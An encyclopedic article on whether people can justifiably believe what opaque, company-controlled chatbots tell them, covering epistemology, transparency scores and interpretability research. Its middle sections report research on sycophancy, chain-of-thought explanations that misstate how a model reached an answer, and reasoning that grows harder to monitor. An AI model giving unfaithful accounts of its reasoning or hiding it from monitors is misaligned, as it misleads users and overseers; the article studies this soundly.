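# Chatbot epistemology: whether people can justifiably believe what privately controlled, opaque language models tell them

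## What it takes to be justified in believing a chatbot

Chatbot epistemology is the study of when, if ever, a person may reasonably believe what a chatbot tells them. A chatbot here means a product such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, built around a large language model, which is a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief. Chatbots are a new and difficult case for it because their answers are fluent and often right, yet users cannot see how any given answer was produced, partly because companies withhold details and partly because the computation is too large for anyone to follow. The company can also change the system at any time.

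The name "chatbot epistemology" comes from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who proposed a subfield in *Chatbot Epistemology* (2025) that would investigate the risks chatbots pose to people's beliefs, compare what different models can and cannot do, recommend technical improvements and regulation, and explain the difficulties to non-specialists. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues had already asked, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, whether users of the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard could match their trust to how trustworthy the systems were.

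Schneider, writing mostly in August 2024, put the weekly users of OpenAI's GPT models at 100 to 180 million. By December 2026 OpenAI counted more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that relays Bloomberg. The true number of people is probably somewhat lower, because OpenAI admits that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

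Those totals include people who want a poem or a piece of code. The best current figures on using chatbots for information come from the US. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter did so daily. Around four in ten used them to search for information, and 13% to get news. Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so machine-written answers reach more people than chatbots do. ABC News, reporting the same survey, gives 20% for medical advice, but as worded this is a share of chatbot users, whereas Pew's information figure is a share of all adults. About three in ten adults said chatbots help keep them informed and 5% said the opposite, but these answers measure only how informed people feel.

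### A true answer and a justified belief

For example, a woman might come home with a new medicine and ask a chatbot whether she can take it with one she already uses. The chatbot confidently says yes and gives two lines of explanation. The answer is correct, and she believes it and takes both medicines.

Her belief is true, but it may not be justified, meaning reasonable for her to hold. If the model behind the chatbot would have answered yes for almost any pair of medicines, she was lucky to get a correct answer. Schneider gives the example of a delusional person who sends you to a café he has imagined on Union Street, where by coincidence a real one opened the day before. Your belief about where to find coffee is true, but it isn't knowledge. A justified belief can also be false, as when a careful pharmacist relies on the best reference book available and hits its one misprint.

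Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that these three conditions are not quite enough, but most philosophers still think knowledge requires justification. Justification matters to the woman with the medicines for a more practical reason. She has no independent way to know the truth, or she would not have asked, so the most she can do is form her beliefs in a way that deserves confidence. Philosophers disagree about what that takes.

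### What different philosophers would ask her

Internalists hold that justification depends on reasons the believer can become aware of, so they would ask what reasons the woman has for believing the answer. A pharmacologist in her place might have a direct reason, such as knowing how the body breaks down both drugs. Most patients lack such knowledge and must rely on reasons for trusting the source. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila 2024) illustrates the difference with a mathematical proof, where a person can either follow the steps or accept the conclusion because the proof is dependable. Hila holds that people who defer in this way still have a duty to assess what they are deferring to. If the woman's only reason is that the answer sounded confident, an internalist would consider it weak, since wrong answers can sound just as confident.

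Reliabilists judge a belief by the process that caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces the theory in its main form to a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman. On Goldman's account, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows this. Eyesight and memory qualify, but wishful thinking and guesswork don't. Goldman left the required success rate vague, though it has to be well above half and need not be 100%. Reliabilism is the main form of externalism, the view that justification can depend on facts outside the believer's own perspective.

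So a reliabilist wants to know how often beliefs formed the way she formed hers turn out true. Her method could be described as trusting a chatbot, as trusting this particular product on a medical question, or as trusting one version of one model on a question about drug interactions. All three descriptions are accurate, but the success rate may differ depending on which one we use. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and it is more serious for chatbots than for eyesight because the same product can be excellent on one subject and poor on another.

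Internalism and reliabilism can lead to different conclusions about who is justified in believing a chatbot. Suppose two users with the same background and the same past experience with chatbots read the same words on the screen, but one user's chatbot gets 99 in 100 questions of this kind right and the other's gets 60. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes internalism as the claim that people who are alike on the inside are justified in believing the same things. An internalist must therefore treat the two users alike, while a reliabilist can say that only the first is justified, even though neither user could tell whether hers was the more accurate chatbot.

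The standard objection to reliabilism is Laurence BonJour's 1980 case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Simple reliabilism counts this belief as justified, and many readers find that hard to accept. Some reliabilists add a further condition that Norman fails to meet. Goldman later suggested that people judge beliefs against a mental list of processes they have found reliable or unreliable, and that clairvoyance resembles the ones they have found unreliable. A person who believes a chatbot without ever having checked one is in a position close to Norman's. But she usually has some evidence that chatbots can be reliable, because she has seen one be right about something she already knew or has heard from people who have.

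Much of what anyone believes comes from testimony, or what other people tell us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* opens with a friend, a reliable sports reporter, telling you that your team won last night, and then a stranger telling you the same. Reductionists think you need positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable, and that those reasons can't themselves rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists think you have a presumptive right to believe what people say unless you have reason not to. Both views have trouble with some cases. Reductionism seems to rule out a tourist believing a passer-by's directions to the hotel, and non-reductionism seems to allow believing any anonymous blogger.

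The dispute is about whether the woman with the medicines could take the chatbot's yes at face value or needed evidence about the chatbot first. But it isn't obvious that anyone told her anything. One argument for default trust, which goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, is that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth. That argument can't simply be applied to software. Heersmink and colleagues borrow the term "surrogate expert" for tools of this kind, which cannot testify but can point people to what real experts have said.

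She can lose whatever justification she has. Tiozzo's *A Defense of Doxastic Defeaters* defines a defeater as a consideration that reduces or removes the justification for a belief. The textbook chapter *Truth, Knowledge, and Reasonable Belief* distinguishes two kinds. If the leaflet in the box warns against the combination, the woman has a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the answer is false. If she reads that the chatbot has been giving bad drug advice all week, she has an undercutting defeater, which removes her grounds for relying on the answer, even though it may still be right.

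She might also never see the news about the bad advice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* distinguishes defeaters in the believer's mind from defeaters that are facts about her situation. On the usual view, a defeating fact she is unaware of leaves her belief justified but stops it from being knowledge. Goldman's example is a driver who looks at a real barn in a district full of papier-mâché imitations. He has every reason to believe it is a barn, and he happens to be right, but nearly all the others he might have looked at are fakes. A company that changed its model for the worse overnight, without telling anyone, could put a user in the same position. Her answer might be sound even though many of the model's other answers are not, and nothing on her screen would show that the model had changed.

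### What produces the answer

All of these theories involve a source or a process, which takes some work to identify for a chatbot because the product name covers several layers. A change in any layer could turn the woman's yes into a no.

The trained weights, at the bottom, are the billions of numbers that determine which words the model produces. In training, the program repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with what came next, and adjusts the numbers to shrink the error. What the model has learned about the two medicines is spread across those numbers, so there is no entry for the pair that someone could look up and correct. Only the developer can change the weights of a closed model, and it does so by releasing a new version; they do not change while the woman types. Some developers publish their weights, and then anyone with the hardware can modify a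 copy or keep one unchanged. In an ordinary app, she would learn of a new version if the company announced it or changed the label on the screen; otherwise she could at most suspect it from a change in style.

Further training on human feedback adjusts the same weights. People compare or rate answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The company chooses the raters and writes their guidelines, and users contribute a little when they click a thumbs-up. Much of a chatbot's manner, including its confident tone, comes from this training. Because people like to hear that they are right, the training can also push a model towards agreeing with the user even when that makes its answers less accurate, which researchers call sycophancy. If the woman's question revealed that she was hoping for a yes, that hope may have partly caused the answer, and she could not have known this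 from what was on the screen.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the company that the model receives before the user's question. It might require the model to suggest consulting a pharmacist, or forbid specific advice on doses. The company can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. A business that builds an assistant on someone else's model, such as a pharmacy chain, can usually add its own instructions. Some developers publish their system prompts, but most users never see one and would struggle to tell a change in the instructions from a change in the model.

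Many chatbots also search the web and pass what they find to the model along with the question. Schneider stresses that this retrieval step is a separate mechanism and that somebody has to decide what counts as relevant. That decision affects everyone who uses a popular chatbot, though most users don't know anyone made it. Retrieval is the layer most open to outsiders, because although the company tunes the search, anyone who edits or publishes a web page can change the results. Users are also most likely to notice this layer, because chatbots tend to show links. But Schneider complained that in the GPT-4-era model she examined, the linked pages were often only loosely connected to the sentences they accompanied, so the woman would have to open the page to check whether it supports what the chatbot told her.

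Stored memory is the one layer she partly controls. Many products keep notes from earlier conversations and feed some of them back to the model. A note that she has kidney disease could improve the answer about her medicines, while a note that she dislikes being sent to the doctor could make it worse. She adds to these notes by chatting and can often inspect and delete them, but the company decides what the system saves and when it uses it. She may well know that the feature exists without knowing that it shaped this answer. Because stored memory differs between users, a friend's good experience with the same chatbot is weaker evidence for her than it looks.

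Last, some products contain several models and a router, software that decides which model handles each question. The router might send requests that look simple to a cheap, fast model and the rest to a slower, more thorough one. The company sets the rules and can change them without changing any of the models. Unless the app shows which model replied, the user can't tell, and yesterday's run of good answers may have come from a different model than the one answering today.

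Heersmink and colleagues give a small example of how little users can work out about a chatbot from the outside. In March 2023, one of them asked ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa and got 1815 on one occasion and 1802 on another. By July the answer was 1502, which is about right. They guess that feedback from users corrected it. That may be so, but a new version could have produced the same change, and so could chance, since chatbots normally generate text with some randomness. In this case the answer improved, and anyone can check the date in a few seconds, but claims about drug interactions are harder to check.

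### Where the views part

Philosophers disagree first about whether a chatbot's hidden workings matter to justification. People trust their eyes without understanding how they work, and a reliabilist sees no reason to hold chatbots to a higher standard. An internalist replies that a user must at least be able to say why the chatbot deserves belief, and that she can say little about this when its workings are hidden.

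If a chatbot's opacity does not rule out justified belief in what it says, the justification has to rest on its accuracy. It is unclear whether accuracy is enough, and if so, how accurate the chatbot must be, on which subjects, and who should measure this. Some philosophers think that even a very accurate chatbot would lack something a pharmacist has. A pharmacist who answers a question takes responsibility for the answer and can lose a licence over it. On their view, a claim that nobody takes responsibility for is not testimony, however accurate the chatbot is.

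Schneider's challenge of diachronic justification is that findings about a system's reliability today do not extend to its later versions without further study. If she is right, the woman's good experiences last spring, and any published test of the model she was using then, may be weak evidence now. People usually propose regulation as the remedy, either to make companies disclose what they know or to let outsiders inspect the systems. Whether regulation could help depends on which of these problems stands in the way of justification. A published record of model changes might help with Schneider's challenge, but it would not help someone who thinks the problem is that no one can follow the computation.

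## Why chatbots are black boxes to users and to their makers

The woman with the two medicines can see her question and the chatbot's yes, but not what happened in between. People call such a system a black box. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), a paper on machine learning in general, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why a system can be opaque. First, companies keep facts about their systems secret. Second, most people lack the technical knowledge to understand code or a file of weights, even one that anybody may download. Third, some opacity, called intrinsic opacity, comes from the way machine learning works and from its scale, so it would remain even if a company published everything and an expert read it.

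A lack of technical knowledge is probably the mildest of these obstacles, because other people can have the knowledge on the woman's behalf. Few patients can read an X-ray, so they rely on a radiologist. But an expert on language models can only help in this way if the company lets the expert examine the model and the expert can understand what is there. Heersmink and colleagues judged that for most users the chatbots of 2023 lacked both data transparency (knowing what the model learned from) and algorithmic transparency (knowing how it turns a question into an answer). Publication could provide nearly all of the data transparency but much less of the algorithmic transparency.

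### What companies keep secret

The most systematic measure of secrecy is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have compiled since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which companies build products such as chatbots. The index has 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company could make public, with a standard for satisfactory disclosure. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies, so a company with a poor model could score well.

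*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies for transparency, and the average was just under 41 out of 100. IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each. Most of the companies behind popular chatbots did poorly. A middle group of seven that includes OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta averaged 36.

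The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but changes in method explain some of the rise and the later fall. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to report on themselves, and many companies included new information in their reports. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators, made several stricter, and added four companies that all scored low. The nine companies that appeared in both years still averaged about 49. Part of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, 30% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

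Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used in training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Of these, training data matters most to someone deciding whether to believe an answer. If the woman knew whether the model had learned about drug interactions mainly from prescribing references or from internet forums, she would have a reason to trust it more or less. Twelve of the indicators cover how a company acquired its data, and a company can satisfy some of them by naming only the five largest sources of a given kind. OpenAI, Google, Amazon, xAI, Mistral and Midjourney also got no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

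Wan and colleagues also report that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests on which it reports scores. A model trained on the test questions can do well on them without being able to answer new ones, and outsiders can't tell how much to discount a published score for this. This affects even users who would be content with evidence of accuracy.

Releasing the weights does not end the secrecy either. DeepSeek and Alibaba both let anyone download their models, yet they scored 32 and 26, because a model's weights don't include a list of what went into training it. Voluntary commitments and recent laws also increasingly have companies share information privately, according to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). A regulator may then learn things that would help the woman decide, without her learning any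 of them.

### Why the weights do not explain the answer

Even if the company published everything, including the weights, the system prompt and the training data, an expert could rerun the woman's question and check every computation without learning why the model answered yes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the number of computations in the billions for each word. Checking one per second would take more than thirty years for every billion, and would show only whether the computer had done its multiplications correctly.

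Language models are opaque even to their makers because nobody wrote the steps they follow to produce an answer. In an ordinary drug-interaction checker, a programmer has written a rule that checks the two drugs against a table, and another programmer can read that rule. Training a language model doesn't label what any of the weights is for, so it leaves no such rule to read.

Philosophers had already developed a vocabulary for this problem when writing about computer simulations in science. Paul Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know every element of it that is relevant to knowledge. It is essentially epistemically opaque to her if, given her nature, she could not know them all. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) make this more precise by treating the relevant elements as the steps of a justification for the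 result. To know the steps, the person must have access to them and be able to survey them, which means that the justification is finite and she can check it in a finite time.

Durán and Formanek take "could not" in a common-sense way, to mean beyond what people can do with limited time, space and mental capacity. If the standard were logical possibility, hardly anything would be essentially opaque, because there is no contradiction in the idea of a human checking a trillion steps. By their standard, most of computational science is essentially opaque to humans. They think people may still believe its results, because reliability can justify belief when inspection is impossible.

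The two conditions separate secrecy from intrinsic opacity in chatbots quite well. Secrecy denies people access to the steps behind an answer. If the company published those steps, people would have access to them, but nobody could survey them. This is why Schneider expects that even a programmer with a company's proprietary knowledge could explain an answer only in broad strokes.

What a person can survey also depends on what she already understands. Durán and Formanek give the example of a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits. Someone who knows how it works can treat it as a single step. If she understands enough of the hardware in this way, a short program that prints a greeting is not opaque to her. If researchers could find parts of a language model that each do one understandable thing, they could survey its work in much larger steps. Finding such parts is a main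 aim of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained models.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al.) gave some of the most detailed accounts yet of how a commercial model arrives at particular answers. The researchers worked at Anthropic and studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smaller model the company was selling at the time.

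A model of this type processes text with neurons, small units that each output a number that depends on the input, and attention layers, which carry information from one word's position to another's. Researchers had found neurons hard to interpret because a single one often seemed to respond to unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model, using a technique that the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes. This model has 30 million artificial units called features in place of the neurons, which the researchers trained to imitate what the neurons do. Only a few features are active at once, and many of them respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a symptom of a particular disease.

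The replacement imitates the original imperfectly, so for each question the researchers added a correction to make up the difference, which nobody can interpret. They also copied the attention patterns from the original without explaining them. They could then draw a graph of which features had strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer, cut the weak connections, and group similar features by hand.

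Such a graph is a hypothesis about the real model. To test one, the researchers turned particular features up or down in Claude itself and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude continued with "Austin". When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it continued with "Sacramento".

Anthropic's best-known example is the sum 36 + 59. The researchers found that Claude used two parallel paths, rather than recalling a memorised answer or using the method children learn at school. One path estimated the total. The other worked out the last digit, with features that respond to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Combining an estimate in the nineties with a last digit of 5 gives 95.

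The features for the last digit also turned up in text with no visible sum, such as an academic citation where the model had to predict the publication year. The journal's volume number was 36, and the year before its first volume ended in 9, so the publication year had to end in 5. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which is good evidence that they had labelled the feature correctly.

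Then they asked Claude how it had got 95. It answered that it had carried the 1, the method taught in school. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own method of adding because no text describes how a language model adds.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Even in those cases, they captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. Analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort, and a conversation with a chatbot can easily run to thousands of words.

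They also tried medical questions, which are closer to the woman's. They described a patient thirty weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which one further symptom to check. Claude suggested disturbed vision. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition, were active although the prompt never used the word. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude suggested loss of appetite instead, which fits a rival diagnosis. This looks much like a doctor's reasoning, but the case was a textbook one. In another case, about a breathless man with swollen ankles, they couldn't tell whether Claude had compared the two likely diagnoses at all. They warn that tools for inspecting models are not advanced enough to justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert.

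### When the chatbot explains itself

Most users would never think of tracing circuits, since they can ask the chatbot why it gave an answer. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. Researchers call this reasoning faithful when it reliably reflects what produced the answer. If chains of thought were faithful, they would remove a good deal of intrinsic opacity without extra work for the user.

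The explanation of the sum was unfaithful but harmless. Carrying the 1 is a correct method, and anyone who follows it will see that the answer is 95. So an unfaithful explanation may still be a good argument for someone who can check it. But if the chatbot tells the woman with the medicines that the two drugs leave the body by different routes, she can't check that. The explanation reassures her mainly because she thinks it is why the chatbot said yes.

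Anthropic's researchers found that the steps Claude writes out do not always match what they can see inside the model. The steps did match when a problem required the square root of 0.64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, which Claude could not easily work out, its answer sometimes described a calculation of which the researchers found no trace. When the prompt suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it, producing intermediate steps that would lead there.

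Those are single cases. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured how often a model's written reasoning mentions something that changed its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. On average across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In most cases, then, a reader would have found a plausible argument and no sign that the hint had changed the answer. Planted hints are an artificial test, and the two models are old by now, so these rates may not apply to current chatbots answering ordinary questions.

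Written reasoning may have become less informative since. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Leaving steps out isn't quite the same as unfaithfulness, because the steps a model does write need not be false. For a user the difference is small, since either way the text may omit the step that mattered.

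### The neurons turn out to be more readable

Circuit tracing needed a replacement model because researchers believed that neurons were too tangled to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief, which Cammarata's earlier work had helped spread, was largely mistaken. From preliminary audits of one open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it examined.

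On this account, much of the apparent tangle comes from neurons whose development during training looks random only if one sees just the end result. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs. The comparison with 2023 is loose because the models, the tools and the standard for "one job" have all changed. Cammarata also calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on where one sets the thresholds.

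Goodfire's more technical companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examined one open model that sends each piece of text to a few specialised groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activity in those groups raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. About 95% of the time, another model could use the description to distinguish random text from passages that make the neuron fire. Random text is an easy comparison, but using agents is promising because the hours of human work were one of the main limits on circuit tracing.

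At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view through a different approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the output when it fires, whereas earlier researchers had mostly looked at which inputs make it fire. One neuron in an open model from Meta fires both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, which explains the seemingly senseless pairing. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

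They also found that changing one neuron is rarely enough to make a model get a fact wrong, so the fact is not stored in any single place. But the neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to the fact. What a model has learned about two medicines may therefore be scattered across neurons and still be readable to a researcher.

These results would help with surveyability if they hold up, because a neuron with one known job can serve as a single step, like the half-adder. The number of steps is still a problem. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number grows from about 14,000 for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the smallest model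 to about 286,000 in the largest. A two-line answer of perhaps forty tokens would involve more than eleven million neuron activations in the largest model. Reading a description of each one, at one per second without a break, would take over four months.

That figure probably overstates the task. It covers everything the model needs to write normally, including grammar and punctuation, and far fewer neurons may have determined whether it answered yes or no. inneratom-ai credit the research lab Transluce with showing in 2025 that small circuits of neurons can account for some behaviours. Researchers would still have to find the right circuit for each answer and show that they had left out nothing important.

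Secrecy also limits this research. Goodfire and inneratom-ai used open models because outsiders can examine them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a comment on the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the companies knows whether Goodfire's methods apply to commercial models with unpublished architectures, but expects that some would. Only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can find out for the chatbots that most people use.

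### What it would take to explain one answer

To explain the woman's yes, an investigator would need the exact model version that produced it, the system prompt, any stored notes about her, and any web pages the search step retrieved. The company has these, at least for a while. It could publish the version, the system prompt, and its sources of medical training data, and show her the notes and the pages. Withholding this information is secrecy, which a company could end without any scientific advance. The woman would then know what had gone into the answer, and she might notice that the model had relied on an outdated web page or had an instruction to keep answers about drugs short.

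She would still not know how the model got from those inputs to "yes". Research on this question has progressed since Schneider surveyed the field in 2024. An investigator with full access might now get a partial account of some short answers, as in the pre-eclampsia case. It might show that the model had recognised both drugs and connected them with a known interaction, or that it had recognised neither and given the usual reply to questions of this form. Knowing which would help her, because the answer would deserve much less trust in the second case. But a partial account can miss the step that mattered, and somebody would have to explain it to her and vouch for it.

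The companies are mostly developing these tools for other purposes. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of its models' mechanisms, but has shifted over the past year to nearer-term safety work, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour and tracing its causes. That work may make chatbots more trustworthy, but its results go to the developer, and the woman at home with her two medicines would not get an explanation from it.

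## The view that chatbots do not give users justified beliefs

If nobody can explain why the chatbot said yes to the woman with the two medicines, perhaps she shouldn't believe it. Two philosophers have reached roughly this conclusion. Schneider argues that chatbots sometimes make things up and that nobody fully understands them. P. D. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots* (2025), asks how people normally decide whether to believe a stranger's claim and whether those methods work on a chatbot. Both wrote about older systems, Schneider mainly about those from 2024 and Magnus about those from 2023.

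### Schneider's argument

Schneider thinks both reliabilist and internalist justification matter for chatbots, and that if a system can provide only one of them, its users need to know which. She also thinks any verdict applies only to the particular system being judged. She judged that the well-known models of 2024 provided neither kind of justification.

Schneider's short reliabilist case rests mainly on the black box problem and on hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent statements that are made up. She calls both major failures of reliability. Web search might reduce hallucination, but Schneider says that in 2024 it was unclear by how much, and that the search results go into a model that is as opaque as before. She also asks what justifies the rule for deciding which pages are relevant, and what would justify that justification. This is a version of Roderick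 Chisholm's problem of the criterion, an old puzzle about knowledge. She admits that the question may seem too demanding, since it threatens all knowledge, but thinks it is worth asking because popular chatbots reach so many people.

She spends longer on internalism, which she thinks is closer to what everyday users care about. Following a suggestion from Steven Gubka, she lists four things that a user must be able to tell, or must be confident that knowledgeable experts can tell:

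1. how the system generated the answer;
2. where the "reasons" behind the answer came from;
3. that the system was secure from tampering;
4. how to find out what went wrong when an answer is incorrect.

The woman with the medicines can't do any of this herself. She doesn't know how the model produced its yes. Schneider held that GPT-4 wrote its answers from what it had learned in training and added the citations afterwards, so a link under the answer may not show where it came from. If she asks for reasons, the model may make those up as well. She has no way to check for tampering, which even security specialists can miss. Schneider also worries that an authoritarian government or an irresponsible company could train its model to follow a political line. If the woman later learned that the answer was wrong, she couldn't tell whether the cause was the training, an outdated web page or an instruction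 from the company.

### Could she rely on experts instead?

Schneider considers whether the woman could rely on a trustworthy expert who understands the chatbot, but doubts that a suitable one exists. The company's engineers can examine the training data, but they can't follow the computation either, and hallucinations or deliberately planted bad data can mislead them too. They may also feel pressure to keep quiet about defects, because their employer wants to release products quickly and avoid embarrassment. Outside experts are freer to speak, but they can't examine a closed model unless the company publishes it or allows an audit. This is partly why Schneider wants external safety boards with regular access.

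She cites the Anthropic study in which Claude added 36 and 59 by one method and described another as evidence of how little insiders understand. But the study counts somewhat against her point about commercial pressure, because Anthropic published an unflattering result about its own product. The woman still can't know what a company chooses not to publish.

Schneider sees the lack of justification as one part of a larger danger. She argues that users come to depend on chatbots for advice and company so gradually that they never notice a point at which to stop, and she compares them to a frog in slowly heating water.

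### Hidden is not the same as unreliable

By reliabilist standards, Schneider shouldn't count the black box problem as a failure of reliability. A chatbot that nobody understands may still give mostly true answers, and its opacity only makes this harder to check.

Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) traces the demand for transparency to the idea that only examining an algorithm's inner workings could justify belief in its output. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes a contrary view, that people can establish that a black box is reliable without understanding how it works. Schliesser's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026) notes that physicists have long used Monte Carlo simulations (which estimate a result from many random trials) even when nobody could in practice follow what the simulation had done.

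Schneider's reliabilist verdict then rests on hallucination alone, so it depends on how often chatbots hallucinate. She gives no error rate, and she notes that figures on how far searching had reduced hallucination in the main models were unavailable. Error rates have also changed a lot since 2024. Schneider holds that verdicts apply to particular systems, so a verdict on GPT-4 doesn't settle whether the chatbots of late 2026 give users justified beliefs.

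The best reply on her behalf is that opacity weakens the evidence for reliability. Physicists could rerun their simulations and compare the results with experiments. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* likewise considers how the scientific methods used with an algorithm can lessen the worry about opacity or make it worse. Ordinary users have no such methods. If engineers understood how a model handles drug interactions, they could predict which unfamiliar pairs of drugs it would handle badly. Without that understanding, they have to guess from the pairs already tested.

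This reply is good, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Schneider's. It shows that people may be unable to tell whether a chatbot passes the reliabilist test, not that the chatbot fails it.

### Are the four conditions too strict?

Schneider explains reliabilism with the example of seeing an espresso cup in your hand. The example is a problem for the four conditions, because most people couldn't meet them for their own eyesight. You can't say how your brain produced the image of the cup, or trace the fault when you misjudge a distance. Yet few internalists would call your belief in the cup unjustified. They would more likely say that you have a reason for it, because it looks like a cup and you are aware that it does.

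Schneider defines internalism as the view that a believer must be aware of what justifies her belief. The four conditions add the requirement that the believer, or an expert she trusts, know how the source reached its answer. Someone could be an internalist without accepting that requirement.

Doctors are a closer comparison. A patient usually can't say how her doctor reached a diagnosis, and an experienced doctor can't always say either. The patient doesn't know which trials or textbooks the diagnosis was based on, or whether gifts from a drug company influenced it. Doctors also don't always know how a treatment works. They have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades because patients who take it do better, even though its mechanism isn't settled.

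There are weaker standards for justified belief. An article about ChatGPT in The Conversation explains that, on the reductionist view of testimony, you can believe someone who tells you it is raining if you know they were just outside and have no strong reason to doubt them. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) considers whether demanding transparency asks too much of humans and machines, and answers that people want "justification to an extent". The aim is for people who use an AI system to be able to explain the decisions they based on it. The woman might be able to do this without knowing how the model produced the word "yes". She could say that the chatbot had been right about her other medicines, that it had done well in published tests on questions like hers, and that it had linked to the manufacturer's leaflet.

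Defenders of the four conditions can reply that eyesight and doctors have advantages that chatbots lack. People tend to notice mistakes of eyesight quickly, as when someone misses a step and stumbles. A wrong answer about two medicines might do slow damage that the woman never connects with the chatbot. Examiners and licensing boards have already done much of the work of checking doctors on the patient's behalf. Schneider's conditions let a user rely on knowledgeable experts in this way, but she objects that no one has both the access and the independence to check chatbots similarly.

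This is probably the strongest form of her argument. It works well for the conditions about tampering and tracing errors, which a competent inspector could vouch for, but less well for the condition about how the answer arose. Medical examiners check that a candidate knows her subject and can give sensible reasons, without establishing how her brain produces diagnoses. If that is good enough for doctors, an expert who had tested a chatbot thoroughly could support the woman's belief without being able to explain the computation.

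### Magnus's five methods

Magnus largely avoids the objection about strictness, because he asks only whether a user can do with a chatbot what she already does with other sources. He has no general objection to believing machines. For example, he believes an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock.

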